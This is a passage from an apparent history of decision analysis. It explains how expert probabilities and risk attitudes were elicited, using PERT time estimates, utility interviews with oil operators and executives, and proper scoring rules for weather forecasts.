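When the unknown quantity is a proportion, analysts can ask how large a sample would provide as much information as the expert already has. Suppose the firm wants to know what share of its present customers would buy the new pump. The manager says she knows about as much as if she had started out knowing nothing and asked 20 typical customers, of whom 6 had said yes. Those 20 imagined answers are called an equivalent prior sample. *Learning Bayesian Networks* (2013) likewise describes the sample's size as the number of cases seen since complete ignorance, and credits Winkler with showing how to train people to assess it.

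Her answer determines a whole distribution from the beta family, a flexible set of curves between two limits, here 0 and 1. Its average is 6/20, or 0.30, and its standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is 0.10. If the firm then asks 10 real customers and 6 say yes, the analyst adds the real sample to the imaginary one, which makes 12 out of 30 and raises the average to 0.40.

Raiffa and Schlaifer had laid the groundwork for this in their 1961 reference work. Raiffa told Fienberg that they wanted to update probabilities with simple algebra, which required the curves before and after the evidence to belong to the same family. Statisticians call such curves conjugate priors, and Raiffa took credit for working out the idea.

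"Complete ignorance" can be represented by more than one starting point. One convention starts with no cases, while another treats every proportion as equally likely, which amounts to starting with one imaginary yes and one imaginary no. The choice matters more when there are fewer cases. With 6 yeses out of 20, the second convention raises the average from 0.30 to 0.32, but for someone whose knowledge is worth 1 yes in 3, it raises the average from 0.33 to 0.40.

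A less direct approach is to ask about hypothetical future samples. The manager first gives 0.30 as her estimate. The analyst then asks her to imagine that 6 of 10 customers have said yes, and asks for her new estimate. If she says 0.40, her original knowledge must have been equivalent to a sample of 20 customers, because (0.30 × 20 + 6)/(20 + 10) is 0.40. If she says 0.35, the same arithmetic gives 50 customers.

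A difference of five percentage points in one answer multiplies the weight of the manager's opinion by two and a half. The technique assumes that she revises her estimates according to Bayes' theorem, but experiments gave reason to doubt that people do this. Slovic and colleagues describe conservatism, in which people given samples from bags of poker chips changed their probabilities less than the theorem requires. A manager who does the same will appear to know more than she does, and the firm will give too little weight to its real survey.

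### Winkler's comparison

In 1967 Winkler compared four techniques for eliciting an opinion about a proportion: fractiles, a drawn density, an equivalent prior sample and hypothetical future samples. Each set of answers can be turned into a beta distribution, so the analyst can check whether one person's results agree. *Prior knowledge elicitation* (Mikkola, Martin and colleagues, 2021) traces research on elicitation back to Winkler's work.

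If the pump firm's manager says her knowledge is worth a sample of 20 customers, her interquartile range should be roughly 0.23 to 0.37. If she says 50, it should be about 0.26 to 0.34, three fifths as wide. If she gave both answers on the same afternoon, at least one would misstate the bets she was prepared to make. Winkler doubted that she had a true distribution to uncover, so on his view the remedy is to show her both ranges and ask which she would stand by.

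Showing that techniques disagree is much easier than showing which is best, which requires outcomes, or at least evidence that people make better decisions with one technique than with another. Mikkola and colleagues point out that a realistic test requires highly qualified experts to do complicated work with unfamiliar tools. It also needs many participants, because people build their models so differently. They list this difficulty, along with the shortage of convenient software and well-known successes, among the reasons elicitation is still uncommon in statistical practice.

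### Interviews at DuPont and Ford

Raiffa and Schlaifer divided their fellow subjectivists into engineers and scientists. Raiffa told Fienberg that the scientists never asked anybody for a judgment and treated the subject as purely abstract, while the engineers "got their hands dirty". He counted himself and Schlaifer among the engineers, mainly because they had interviewed experts from DuPont and Ford.

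Their chief lesson about wording, as Raiffa recalled it, was "to ask both ways" and to face any inconsistency openly. The marketing manager's interview shows why this helps. The analyst first named a probability, and she answered with a sales figure of 9,000. He then named a sales figure, and she answered with a probability of 0.30. Each answer looked reasonable alone, and he found the mistake only because he had asked both ways. If he had asked every question in the same form, her answers might have been consistent and still rested on the same oversight.

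The interviewers had told the experts beforehand to expect contradictions. This mattered because an engineer who thinks he is being examined has a reason to defend his first answer, or to keep his later ones in line with it. If he does, the check is useless. Renooij similarly advises that the expert should not feel challenged at any point in the interview, and that the analyst should avoid coaching him. She also reports that, in practice, experts dislike writing down numbers for their opinions, because numbers suggest an accuracy they feel they cannot provide, and that they would rather mark a scale. Raiffa's experts may have been willing to talk and still have felt uneasy about giving figures.

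Asking both ways also roughly doubles the number of questions. Renooij advises keeping sessions under an hour, because the work tires the expert more than the analyst. The analyst must therefore choose between covering more uncertainties and checking fewer of them properly. If he can work out roughly which probabilities could change the decision, he can ask both ways only about those.

Agreement between the answers to the two forms is weaker evidence than disagreement, because an expert with a good memory can make the second answer fit the first, and a confident expert can be wrong in both. The technique also did not cure overconfidence, since the ranges that Raiffa and Schlaifer collected were still too narrow.

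Companies rarely published such work. One exception was a pricing analysis at DuPont, which the marketing researcher Paul Green published in 1963. A market specialist has to make more judgments for a pricing decision than for a simple launch decision, because the price the firm chooses affects the sales she is estimating. She needs a separate sales curve for each price, and often a probability for how competitors will respond.

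Suppose the pump firm earns $1,000 on each pump and is thinking of cutting the price by $150. At the present price, the manager expects to sell 6,800 pumps, which would bring in $6.8 million before fixed costs. After a cut, she expects to sell 6,500 if the main rival matches it and 9,000 if he does not, and she puts the chance that he will match it at 0.7. Expected sales are then 7,250 pumps at $850 each, or about $6.2 million, so the firm should keep its present price. The cut would raise expected earnings only if the chance of a matching cut were below about 0.4. The analyst therefore knows to test her estimate of 0.7, and he can do so by asking for both the chance that the rival will match the cut and the chance that he will not.

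### Three time estimates for the Polaris missile

The US Navy was meanwhile collecting engineers' judgments on a far larger scale. In January 1958 it started a project called PERT to improve the scheduling of its Fleet Ballistic Missile, later known as Polaris. The team came from the Navy's Special Projects Office, the consultants Booz, Allen & Hamilton, and Lockheed, the main missile contractor. The office's *Program Evaluation Research Task Summary Report Phase 1* (1958) describes how the team questioned people. *Application of a Technique for Research and Development Program Evaluation*, a 1959 journal article, presented the method to a wider public.

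The programme might involve 5,000 events, such as the end of a test or the delivery of a part, and hardly any of the work had a precedent. Engineers told the team that the only realistic way to predict a development time was to give a range. The team did not trust the dates in existing plans and contracts, which showed no uncertainty and were often set in haste. They wanted estimates from the people who would do the work or supervise it directly. Even those people might be biased towards their company's commitments, so the team suggested getting a second opinion where possible, for example by asking a Lockheed technician about work at Aerojet, which made the rocket motors. They also hoped that official schedules would not influence answers about small, detailed tasks, which the schedules seldom covered.

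A well-qualified interviewer was to explain three questions to the engineer, who could send later estimates in on forms.

- The optimistic time, a, is one that the engineer has practically no hope of beating, though good luck might bring him close to it.
- The likely time, m, is the single most probable one.
- The pessimistic time, b, is one that the work will not exceed "barring acts of God", meaning events such as wrecks or unusual strikes that no reasonable plan would anticipate.

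The pessimistic time caused the most trouble, because in research it is hard to name a date by which success is certain. The team also described it to engineers as the time that one in a hundred similar activities might need. They had to decide how to treat outright failure as well. If every expert expected a piece of research to succeed and it failed, the team counted the failure as an act of God. If the experts disagreed, the engineer had to allow time for a failure and a fresh start. An engineer facing ten possible difficulties could reasonably allow for three rather than assume that all ten would occur.

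If an engineer refused to give an upper limit, the interviewer was to go to whoever had decided to include the activity in the programme, and that person had to justify a limit. So the team did not assume that engineers would cooperate fully, at least when asked for an upper limit, which was the answer most like a promise.

### Turning three times into an average

The team turned the three answers into an average and a standard deviation:

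mean = (a + 4m + b)/6

standard deviation = (b − a)/6

If the pump firm's chief engineer thinks the production line will take 4 months at best, 6 most likely, and 14 at worst, the mean is (4 + 24 + 14)/6, or 7 months, and the standard deviation is 10/6, or about 1.7 months.

The team started with the second formula, which rests on a rule of thumb that the standard deviation of a distribution with a single peak is roughly a sixth of its range. They didn't use the likely time as the mean because they believed that work overruns such estimates more often than it finishes early. The answers they had already collected suggested the same thing, since the likely time was nearer the optimistic end in many of them.

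They therefore assumed that activity times follow a beta distribution. Only one such distribution has limits a and b, a peak at m and a standard deviation of a sixth of the range. Finding its mean requires solving a cubic equation, which was too much work for thousands of activities, so they approximated the mean with a straight line. If r is the position of the likely time within the range, from 0 at the optimistic end to 1 at the pessimistic end, the line puts the mean (4r + 1)/6 of the way from a to b. Replacing r by (m − a)/(b − a) gives the formula above.

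| Position of the likely time (r) | Exact position of the mean | Position by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.205 | 0.167 |
| 1/8 | 0.254 | 0.250 |
| 1/4 | 0.323 | 0.333 |
| 3/8 | 0.408 | 0.417 |
| 1/2 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

The approximation is good except when the likely time equals the optimistic one. For the chief engineer's answers, the exact mean is 6.93 months, and the approximation gives 7. The assumption of a beta distribution had much less support. The team wrote that it had chosen the distribution by intuition "because empirical evidence is lacking".

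They acknowledged that the result was arbitrary. The formula puts the mean a third of the way from the likely time to the middle of the range, and they remarked that a quarter, a half or a tenth might be better. For the chief engineer, a tenth would give 6.3 months and a half would give 7.5. They planned to keep the fraction adjustable in the computer program and to reconsider it as actual times came in.

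The formula for the standard deviation treats the pessimistic time as a limit that no activity passes, but the interviewer could describe it as a time that a hundredth of similar activities might need. If both of an engineer's outer figures are really one-in-a-hundred points on a bell-shaped curve, the distance between them is 4.65 standard deviations, not 6. Dividing by 6 then makes the standard deviation 22% too small, even if the engineer has judged his own uncertainty perfectly.

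### From single tasks to a finishing date

To predict a finishing date, the team added the mean times along the longest chain of activities, which they called the critical path. They also added the variances (the squares of the standard deviations) and assumed that the total time followed a bell curve. In their worked example, the last event had an expected date of week 92 and a variance of 38, so its standard deviation was about 6 weeks. The event was scheduled for week 82, and the chance of meeting that date was 0.05.

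Adding variances assumes the errors are unrelated, so that time saved on some tasks tends to offset delays on others. Sixteen tasks with a standard deviation of 2 weeks each would then have a combined standard deviation of 8 weeks. But if all the engineers share an unfounded optimism about a new fuel, their errors will be in the same direction, and the combined standard deviation could be as high as 32 weeks.

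The team discussed another error at length. When two tasks run in parallel and the next one needs both, it can't start until the later one finishes. If each should take 12 months with a standard deviation of 1 month, both will be done after 12.5 months on average. A calculation that follows only the longest path leaves out the extra half month, and the team guessed that such omissions might make the whole forecast a couple of months too early. They kept the simpler calculation because it was quick and managers could see from it which delays would hold up the missile.

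Other analysts soon examined the formulas. In 1964, *An Analytical Study of the PERT Assumptions* treated the beta distribution and the rule for the standard deviation as possible sources of error in each activity. A year later, *The Estimation of the Mean and Variance of a "PERT" Activity Time* objected that the method implicitly fixed how lopsided the distribution could be and proposed letting the three estimates determine it.

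The Navy Special Projects Office acknowledged that the quality of the engineers' judgments limited the whole method. Better arithmetic could not make up for poor answers, so changing the questions was more promising. In 1993 *Better Estimation of PERT Activity Time Parameters* recommended formulas that also use three points, but points that people can judge more reliably than PERT's. For example, an engineer who has no idea what the worst possible delay would be may still be able to name a date that he has a fair chance of missing. When the answers were accurate, the new formulas came several orders of magnitude closer than PERT's to the true means and variances of beta distributions.

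## How oil operators and executives were asked for utilities in the 1960s

The pump firm's engineer and marketing manager can supply the probabilities, but only the owners can say how much risk they will accept. Hammond, who taught business decision making at Harvard, made this a separate step. The analyst defined the decision maker's attitude to risk after setting out the options, the probabilities and the money at stake, and before looking for the best choice. Nobody knows offhand that staying out of the pump market has a utility of 0.52 for him, so the analyst had to offer simple gambles and work out the utilities from the answers.

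### Two ways to ask

Suppose an independent oil operator holds a lease and is deciding whether to drill. A dry hole would cost him $100,000, and the best find he can hope for would gain him $600,000. The analyst gives the loss a utility of 0 and the gain a utility of 1, and then has to assign utilities to the sums in between.

One way is to fix the odds and ask for a sum. The analyst asks what sure amount would be as good as an even chance of gaining $600,000 or losing $100,000. The operator would take $150,000 over the gamble, but would take the gamble over $20,000. The analyst narrows the range until the operator has no preference, which happens at $80,000, his certainty equivalent. If gaining $600,000 has a utility of 1 and losing $100,000 has a utility of 0, the gamble has an expected utility of 0.5, so a gain of $80,000 also has a utility of 0.5. The gamble's average gain is $250,000,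 so he would give up $170,000 of expected gain to avoid the risk.

The other way is to fix the sums of money and ask for the probability. The operator can leave the lease alone and gain nothing, or drill a well that will either bring in $600,000 or lose $100,000. He says he would drill if the chance of success were at least one in three. That probability, 0.33, is his probability equivalent for a gain of zero and, by von Neumann and Morgenstern's definition, also his utility for it. Someone who cared only about expected money would drill at any chance above one in seven.

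Even odds are easy to imagine, but the analyst uses each certainty equivalent to build the next gamble, so an early error affects the whole curve. With probability equivalents, every gamble has the same two prizes, so an error in one answer does not affect the others. However, the operator must have a feel for the difference between a 0.33 chance and a 0.40 chance.

Four answers are enough for a rough curve.

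| Question | Answer | Point on the curve |
|---|---|---|
| What sum equals an even chance of −$100,000 or +$600,000? | +$80,000 | +$80,000 has utility 0.50 |
| What sum equals an even chance of −$100,000 or +$80,000? | −$30,000 | −$30,000 has utility 0.25 |
| What sum equals an even chance of +$80,000 or +$600,000? | +$280,000 | +$280,000 has utility 0.75 |
| What chance of +$600,000, and otherwise −$100,000, equals no gain or loss? | 1/3 | Zero has utility 0.33 |

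The answer of −$30,000 means that he would pay that much to get out of the gamble. The analyst can check the curve by asking what certain sum he would value the same as an even chance of losing $30,000 or gaining $280,000. The average utility of those two outcomes is 0.5, so the operator should again say about $80,000. If he says $120,000, he has to change one of his answers.

### Deciding one drilling venture

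The operator's geologist puts the chance of a dry hole at 0.60, a modest find at 0.25 and a large one at 0.15. A partner has offered to pay half the cost for half the proceeds. The analyst draws a smooth curve through the operator's answers and reads off the utility of each result.

| Result | Probability | Drilling alone | Utility | Half share | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry hole | 0.60 | −$100,000 | 0 | −$50,000 | 0.20 |
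| Modest find | 0.25 | +$150,000 | 0.60 | +$75,000 | 0.49 |
| Large find | 0.15 | +$600,000 | 1 | +$300,000 | 0.77 |
| Expected value | | +$67,500 | 0.30 | +$33,750 | 0.36 |

Leaving the lease undrilled has a utility of 0.33, so the operator should not drill alone, even though he would make money on average. He should accept the partner's offer, which halves his expected gain but also halves the loss that worries him. *Decision Analysis and Its Application* recounts how an independent producer later made a similar choice with real wells, using a decision tree and his own attitude to risk to decide between two drilling sites.

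### Grayson's oil operators

Jackson Grayson, a doctoral student at Harvard, was one of the first to question people in business this way. He thought drilling decisions badly needed some method. Novel Investor's *Decisions Under Uncertainty by C. Jackson Grayson Jr* quotes him as writing that operators sometimes acted on "hunches, rumors, waves of optimism" or what they had eaten for breakfast.

Grayson first planned only to describe how operators made decisions. Raiffa persuaded him to also ask how they should decide, which brought in questions about seismic surveys and sharing risks among partners. The American Oil & Gas Historical Society's *Oil & Gas Families* dates the finished dissertation to 1958, and Grayson's book came out in 1960, so Raiffa was several years off when he told Fienberg that he read the thesis proposal in the academic year 1961–62.

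Grayson described imaginary drilling ventures to the operators, stating the cost of the well and the payoff, and looked for the lowest chance of success at which each man would drill. These were probability equivalents, posed as the kind of decision the operators made in their work. He collected probabilities separately from geologists, who gave him their personal chances of a dry hole and of finds of several sizes. He could put these directly on the branches of a decision tree without drawing a curve through fractiles.

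The operators' utility curves did not look like Bernoulli's logarithmic curve, which is concave: it flattens as money increases. Someone with a concave curve is risk-averse and would rather receive a gamble's average payoff for certain than take the gamble. Someone with a convex curve, which gets steeper, is risk-seeking and prefers the gamble. Fishburn and Kochenberger (1978), in *Two-Piece von Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Functions*, re-analysed ten of Grayson's curves. They split each curve at a reference point, where its slope or bend changed noticeably, and fitted simple formulas to the two parts. Six of the ten operators were risk-seeking above that point, and all ten curves were steeper below it.

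The reference point was zero for six operators. For the other four it was a loss of between $50,000 and $150,000, possibly because they regarded the cost of an ordinary dry hole as a normal expense and worried only about larger losses. The evidence about losses is thin, because no operator's curve had more than five points below the reference point, and two had only one.

### Managers at a chemical company and elsewhere

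In 1963 Paul Green published a study of chemical-company managers in which he asked about percentage returns on investment instead of dollars. Fishburn and Kochenberger found a reference point at a 20% return in all three of the curves they used from the study. The managers were risk-averse below it and risk-seeking above it. Such a manager would prefer a sure 10% to an even chance of nothing or 20%, but would prefer an even chance of 20% or 40% to a sure 30%. Perhaps the company expected about 20%, so a manager who missed it would be in trouble and one who just reached it would get no credit. Percentages don't show how much money is at risk, and a 10% loss is trivial on a $50,000 investment but serious on one of $50 million.

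Ralph Swalm questioned about 100 executives for a 1966 *Harvard Business Review* article. He presented the gambles as business decisions with even chances and scaled the sums to the decisions each man normally made. Fishburn and Kochenberger re-analysed 13 of his curves. The table shows how many curves of each shape they found in each study. The last column gives how many times steeper the typical curve was below the reference point than above it. Only that column includes the two operators with just one point below the reference point.

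| Shape of the curve | Grayson | Green | Swalm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse above and below | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Risk-averse above, risk-seeking below | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Risk-seeking above, risk-averse below | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Risk-seeking above and below | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Median ratio of slopes | 7.7 | 5.2 | 2.6 |

Including four curves from two later studies, 28 cases had a classifiable shape, and only three were risk-averse throughout, the shape that economists and analysts had often assumed everyone's curve had. The people with the other 25 curves were not necessarily fond of gambling. Most ventures can end in either a gain or a loss, and someone whose curve is much steeper for losses will be cautious about such ventures. An executive with a ratio of 5 would accept an even chance of losing $10,000 only if he stood to gain at least $50,000. The risk-seeking part below zero matters when every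 possible result is a loss, as when a company must either settle a lawsuit or fight it.

Differences in the questions may partly explain the contrast between oil operators and executives. Grayson varied the odds while Swalm kept them even, and later experiments found that the form of the question changes the answers. Fishburn and Kochenberger also warned that their sample was not random, since they could use only published curves.

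Executives differed a great deal even within one of Swalm's groups. Among the six published curves from his group A, the ratio of slopes ranged from 0.8 to 14.8. To accept an even chance of losing $10,000, the boldest of these men would have required a possible gain of about $8,000, and the most cautious about $148,000. According to Smith's *Risk Sharing, Fiduciary Duty, and Corporate Risk Attitudes* (2004), which cites Swalm's study among others, such differences also arise within single firms. Whether a firm makes an investment may therefore depend on which executive reviews the proposal.

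### Gains and losses, or total assets?

Grayson and Swalm asked about gains and losses. Raiffa and Schlaifer found that asking about asset positions produced different utilities, and they chose to use those answers. Suppose the oil operator has $200,000 in total. The analyst would ask what level of assets he would find exactly as good as an even chance of ending up with $100,000 or $800,000. The amounts at stake are the same as before, but the question does not mention gains or losses.

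The argument for asset positions is that what money can do for a person depends on how much he ends up with. The operator's answers lie close to a logarithmic curve for someone with $200,000. On this curve, the certainty equivalent of an even chance of two asset positions is the square root of their product. For $100,000 and $800,000 this is about $283,000, a gain of $83,000, compared with the operator's answer of $80,000. The next table applies the same curve to richer operators. The middle column gives the certainty equivalent of an even chance of losing $100,000 or gaining $600,000, and the last column gives the certainty equivalent of drilling the well alone.

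| Total assets | Even chance of −$100,000 or +$600,000 | Drilling alone |
|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | +$83,000 | −$13,000 |
| $400,000 | +$148,000 | +$18,000 |
| $1 million | +$200,000 | +$43,000 |
| $2 million | +$223,000 | +$54,000 |
| $10 million | +$244,000 | +$65,000 |

The operator has the same taste for risk in every row, and only his starting assets change. If the analyst draws the operator's utility curve over gains and losses when he has $200,000, the curve will be out of date once he strikes oil. With $1 million he should drill the well alone, but the old curve would still imply that he shouldn't. A curve drawn over total assets remains usable, because the analyst only has to start from a different point on it.

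Raiffa told Fienberg that questions about increments "invited all kinds of zero illusions". Suppose an operator with $200,000 in assets faces a lawsuit that has an even chance of costing him $100,000 or nothing, and he can settle for $50,000. If he is asked about losses and has a curve like most of Swalm's, he would fight, because settling makes a loss certain and fighting may avoid it. The same choice described in terms of assets is between a sure $150,000 and an even chance of $100,000 or $200,000, and he might well prefer the sure sum. On the logarithmic curve, he should pay up to $59,000 to settle.

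Harry Markowitz had argued in 1952 that changes in wealth were what people cared about. In 1948, Milton Friedman and Savage had tried to explain why the same person buys insurance and gambles, using a utility curve with bends at particular levels of income. Markowitz tied the bends to present wealth instead, so that they moved when a person became richer or poorer. His curve was convex for large losses, concave for smaller ones, convex for modest gains and concave for large gains. On this account, poor and rich people could both buy lottery tickets, each in proportion to their means.

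Markowitz's idea better describes the behaviour in the interviews, because Fishburn and Kochenberger's reference points were mostly at zero, where a logarithmic curve over total assets has no special bend. Raiffa and Schlaifer could accept this and still prefer asset positions, since they wanted to help people decide rather than reproduce their habits. Savage had similarly corrected his own answers to Allais's problem. Other analysts were more willing to accept the bend at zero when giving advice. Harvey's *A Prescriptive Model for Averse-Prone Risk Attitudes*, for example, started from the finding that most people are risk-averse about gains and risk-seeking about losses in many settings.

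Asking about asset positions is also awkward in a large company. An executive of a firm worth $1 billion would have to compare final values of $1,000.3 million and $999.9 million, and he would probably subtract the billion and think about a gain of $300,000 and a loss of $100,000 instead. The question is more natural for an independent operator, who knows roughly what he owns and has to live on it.

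Raiffa gave conflicting accounts of what asking about assets achieved. He told Fienberg in an interview that it changed people's answers about utility, but wrote in his memoir that it made experts "calibrated better." Nobody can check a preference for $80,000 over a gamble against events, so the memoir may refer to a separate finding about probabilities. Experts might conceivably give better fractiles for a firm's assets at the end of the year than for its profit, but Raiffa offered no figures. The interview gives the more plausible reason for asking about assets, and it supports only the claim that the answers differed, not that either set was more accurate.

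### From a curve to a single number

John Pratt, who worked with Raiffa and Schlaifer at Harvard, published a measure of risk aversion in 1964 that made curves easier to compare. Since the zero and the unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, he used the rate at which the slope falls, relative to the slope itself:

risk aversion at x = −u″(x)/u′(x)

Here u′ is the slope of the utility curve and u″ is the rate at which the slope changes. Changing the zero or unit of the utility scale does not change the ratio. Analysts often prefer its reciprocal, the risk tolerance, because it is a sum of money. For a logarithmic curve, the risk tolerance equals total assets.

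The measure gives a quick estimate of a certainty equivalent:

certainty equivalent ≈ expected value − variance/(2 × risk tolerance)

For the operator with $10 million, the formula values drilling alone at about $64,500, which is almost exactly right. For the one with $200,000, it gives a loss of $47,000 instead of the correct $13,000. The formula is meant for gambles that are small compared with the risk tolerance, and he could lose half of what he owns on this well.

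Ronald Howard reduced the interview to a single question, asking for the largest sum r for which a person would take an even chance of winning r or losing half of r. Smith explains that r is approximately the person's risk tolerance. The operator with $200,000 and a logarithmic utility curve would answer $200,000.

Howard's question is also quite accurate for an exponential curve, which has the same risk tolerance everywhere:

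u(x) = −exp(−x/r)

On this curve, the certainty equivalent of a gamble does not depend on wealth, so the analyst gets the same recommendation whether he writes the results as gains and losses or as asset positions. He can also easily check whether a more precise value of r would change the decision. The operator should drill alone only if r is above about $320,000. If the operator says $200,000 and seems unlikely to have meant more than $250,000, there is no point in refining the curve. But the curve cannot describe someone who becomes bolder as he gets richer, and the analyst has to ask again after a large gain or loss.

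### A risk policy for a whole company

In a study published in 1968, Carl Spetzler interviewed 36 executives of one company about imaginary capital investments and found that their attitudes to risk varied widely. He then worked with the company's senior officers towards a single utility curve for its investment decisions. Smith notes that many decision analysts came to recommend that a firm use a single curve. Under this approach, the firm states its attitude to risk, perhaps even in its charter, and employees and shareholders accept it by choosing to join.

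The firm still has to choose which utility curve to use. Averaging 36 sets of answers would give equal weight to the boldest and the most timid executive, and copying the president's would make one man's attitude to risk the firm's policy. In later interviews with top executives, Howard typically found risk tolerances of about one-sixth of the book value of a firm's equity. This is far more cautious than the logarithmic curve, whose risk tolerance is a person's entire wealth. If the pump firm has no debts, a sixth of its $10 million is $1.67 million. With an exponential curve and that risk tolerance, launching the pump would be as bad as losing $3.6 million for certain. With the logarithmic curve, it was as bad as losing only about $160,000.

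Even so, with a risk tolerance of a sixth of its equity, a big company should be almost indifferent to small risks. Suppose a manager in a firm worth $1 billion can take an even chance of gaining $300,000 or losing $100,000. With a risk tolerance of $167 million, the firm should subtract only about $120 for risk from the venture's expected value of $100,000. A manager who finds it equally attractive to accept or refuse the venture has a risk tolerance of about $164,000, a thousandth of the firm's. Judging by the slopes that Fishburn and Kochenberger fitted, six of Swalm's thirteen executives would have refused it.

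Such refusals are expensive if many managers make them. Twenty unrelated ventures of this kind would bring in a total of $2 million on average, with only a 0.6% chance of an overall loss. But each manager considers a single venture with an even chance of failing, and he may expect to take the blame if it does. His answers may therefore be a poor guide to the firm's interests, even if they sensibly reflect his own.

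Smith argues that even Howard's figure is much too low for a large public company. He imagines a shareholder with a personal risk tolerance of $100,000 who has $10,000 in the stock of a company worth $10 billion. She bears a millionth of the company's losses, so she would want it to act as if its risk tolerance were $100 billion. Smith concludes more generally that if shareholders have no more than about 5% of their wealth in a firm, its risk tolerance should be at least as large as its market value. He accepts that bankruptcy and emergency borrowing have costs that a simple gamble leaves out, but thinks they are too small to explain the gap.

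A manager who has his entire wealth in the company and a risk tolerance of one-sixth of that wealth would want exactly the policy that Howard's executives described. Smith thinks the manager should set that interest aside because he has a legal duty of loyalty to the shareholders. If the owners of the pump firm have all their money in the business, this argument gives them no reason to be bolder. They would bear the firm's losses in full, so their own attitude to risk is the right one for it.

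## Scoring rules and the record of weather forecasters, 1950 to 1980

An employer who keeps a record can grade an expert's probabilities, though not his attitude to risk. But an expert who knows he will be graded may start choosing his answers to score well. Weather forecasters met this problem before decision analysts did. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, complained that a forecaster often had to choose between ignoring the official scores and "playing the system". He wanted a score that would give a forecaster no reason to say anything except what he thought.

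### A score that makes honesty pay

The most obvious way to score a forecaster, by the gap between his forecast and the result, rewards him for claiming certainty he doesn't have. Suppose he believes that the chance of rain is 0.7, and the result counts as 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. If he says 0.7, his penalty will be 0.3 if it rains and 0.7 if it doesn't, or 0.42 on average. If he says 1, his average penalty will be 0.30, the lowest he can get.

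Brier squared the gap. The penalty for reporting a probability r is then (1 − r)² if the event happens and r² if it does not. Someone who believes that the true chance is p expects a penalty of

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)²

The first term on the right depends only on what he believes, so he can't change it by reporting something else. The second is zero if he reports p and positive if he reports any other number. He therefore expects the lowest penalty when he reports what he believes. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule.

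The table shows the penalties for a forecaster who believes the probability of an event is 0.7. The last column gives his expected penalty under the logarithmic rule, which is also proper.

| Forecast | Penalty if it rains | Penalty if it stays dry | Expected penalty | Expected logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.22 | 0.64 |
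| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 | infinite |

A forecaster who believes 0.7 but says 0.9 raises his expected penalty from 0.21 to 0.25. He could get 0.25 with no knowledge of the weather by saying 0.5 every day. Yates, Zhu and colleagues (1989), in *Probability Judgment Accuracy*, call a person who always says 0.5 a uniform judge, and point out that it is quite possible to do worse.

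Brier's own formula adds the penalty for the rain forecast to the equal penalty for the no-rain forecast, so his scores are twice as large as those for the rain forecast alone and run from 0 to 2. He illustrated it with ten real forecasts, and it rained on three of the ten occasions. The forecaster scored 0.19. Someone who had said 0.3 every time would have scored 0.42, and saying 0.2 every time would have scored 0.44. Brier wrote that a forecaster who gave only zeros and ones without the skill to justify it was "fooling nobody but himself", and he thought a little experience would stop forecasters from doing this.

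### The logarithmic rule

Under the logarithmic rule, the penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. If he gave rain a probability of 0.7, the penalty is 0.36 when it rains and 1.20 when it stays dry. The expected penalty is −p ln r − (1 − p) ln(1 − r), and its slope with respect to r is (r − p)/(r(1 − r)). The slope is negative when r is below p and positive when r is above it, so the expected penalty is again lowest at r = p.

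The quadratic and logarithmic rules differ most in how they penalize near-certain forecasts that turn out wrong. Suppose one forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.99, another gives it 0.9999, and it stays dry. Their quadratic penalties are almost the same, at 0.98 and just under 1, but their logarithmic penalties are 4.6 and 9.2. A third forecaster who said 1 would have an infinite logarithmic penalty, which no later success could offset. This severity is attractive when someone has declared a dam failure impossible, but it also lets one mistyped figure ruin a good forecaster's yearly average.

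The logarithmic and Brier rules also differ when there are more than two possible outcomes. Suppose two marketing managers each give low sales a probability of 0.5. One puts the other 0.5 on medium sales, and the other splits it equally between medium and high. If sales turn out low, both receive the same logarithmic penalty, because only the probability of the actual outcome counts. Brier's formula gives the first manager a penalty of 0.50 and the second 0.375, although both gave low sales the same probability.

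### Calibration and the power to tell cases apart

A single average score does not show what a forecaster is good at. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split Brier's score into three parts, which Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976), in *Calibration of Probabilities*, set out in their review of the subject. For rain forecasts the split is

score = b(1 − b) + average of (r − f)² − average of (f − b)²

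Here b is the share of all days on which it rained, r is the forecast, and f is the share of days with that forecast on which it rained. The first part measures how uncertain the weather was, which the forecaster cannot control. The second is his calibration error. The third is his resolution, the extent to which he sorted the days into groups that differed in how often it rained.

The next table applies the formula to three forecasters over the same 100 days, on 30 of which it rained.

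| Forecasts | Calibration error | Resolution | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 every day | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 0.1 on 60 days (6 wet), 0.6 on 40 days (24 wet) | 0 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| 0 on the same 60 days, 0.8 on the same 40 days | 0.022 | 0.06 | 0.172 |

The forecaster who says 0.3 every day is perfectly calibrated, but his forecasts add nothing to the long-run frequency of rain, which anyone can find in an almanac. The last forecaster is overconfident but much more useful, because he separates wet days from dry ones as well as the second does. A listener who knew his record could read his 0 as 0.1 and his 0.8 as 0.6, and would then have forecasts as good as the second forecaster's.

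Savage gave an extreme example in a paper on elicitation published in December 1971, a month after his death. Sono (2006), in *個人的確率の抽出に関する1971年のサヴェジ氏の論文の第10節について*, a Japanese commentary on the paper's practical section, quotes his remark about an expert who always gives a tiny probability to what happens and to nothing else. Savage called him a "perfect fool" and noted that he would be as useful as someone who knew everything. But correcting an expert's forecasts in this way works only while he is unaware of it. If he suspects that his listener tempers his forecasts, he may exaggerate to compensate, and the listener may then temper them further.

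A forecaster also cannot consistently plan to correct himself. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), Dawid proved that a coherent forecaster who learns each day's result before making the next forecast must be certain he will be well calibrated in the long run. If he thought it rained on only 20% of the days when he was inclined to say 30%, he should have said 20% to begin with. So he could not conclude from any record, however bad, that he was miscalibrated. Dawid regarded this as a serious problem for the theory of coherence, because no realistic forecaster is that sure of himself.

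### What de Finetti and Savage hoped for

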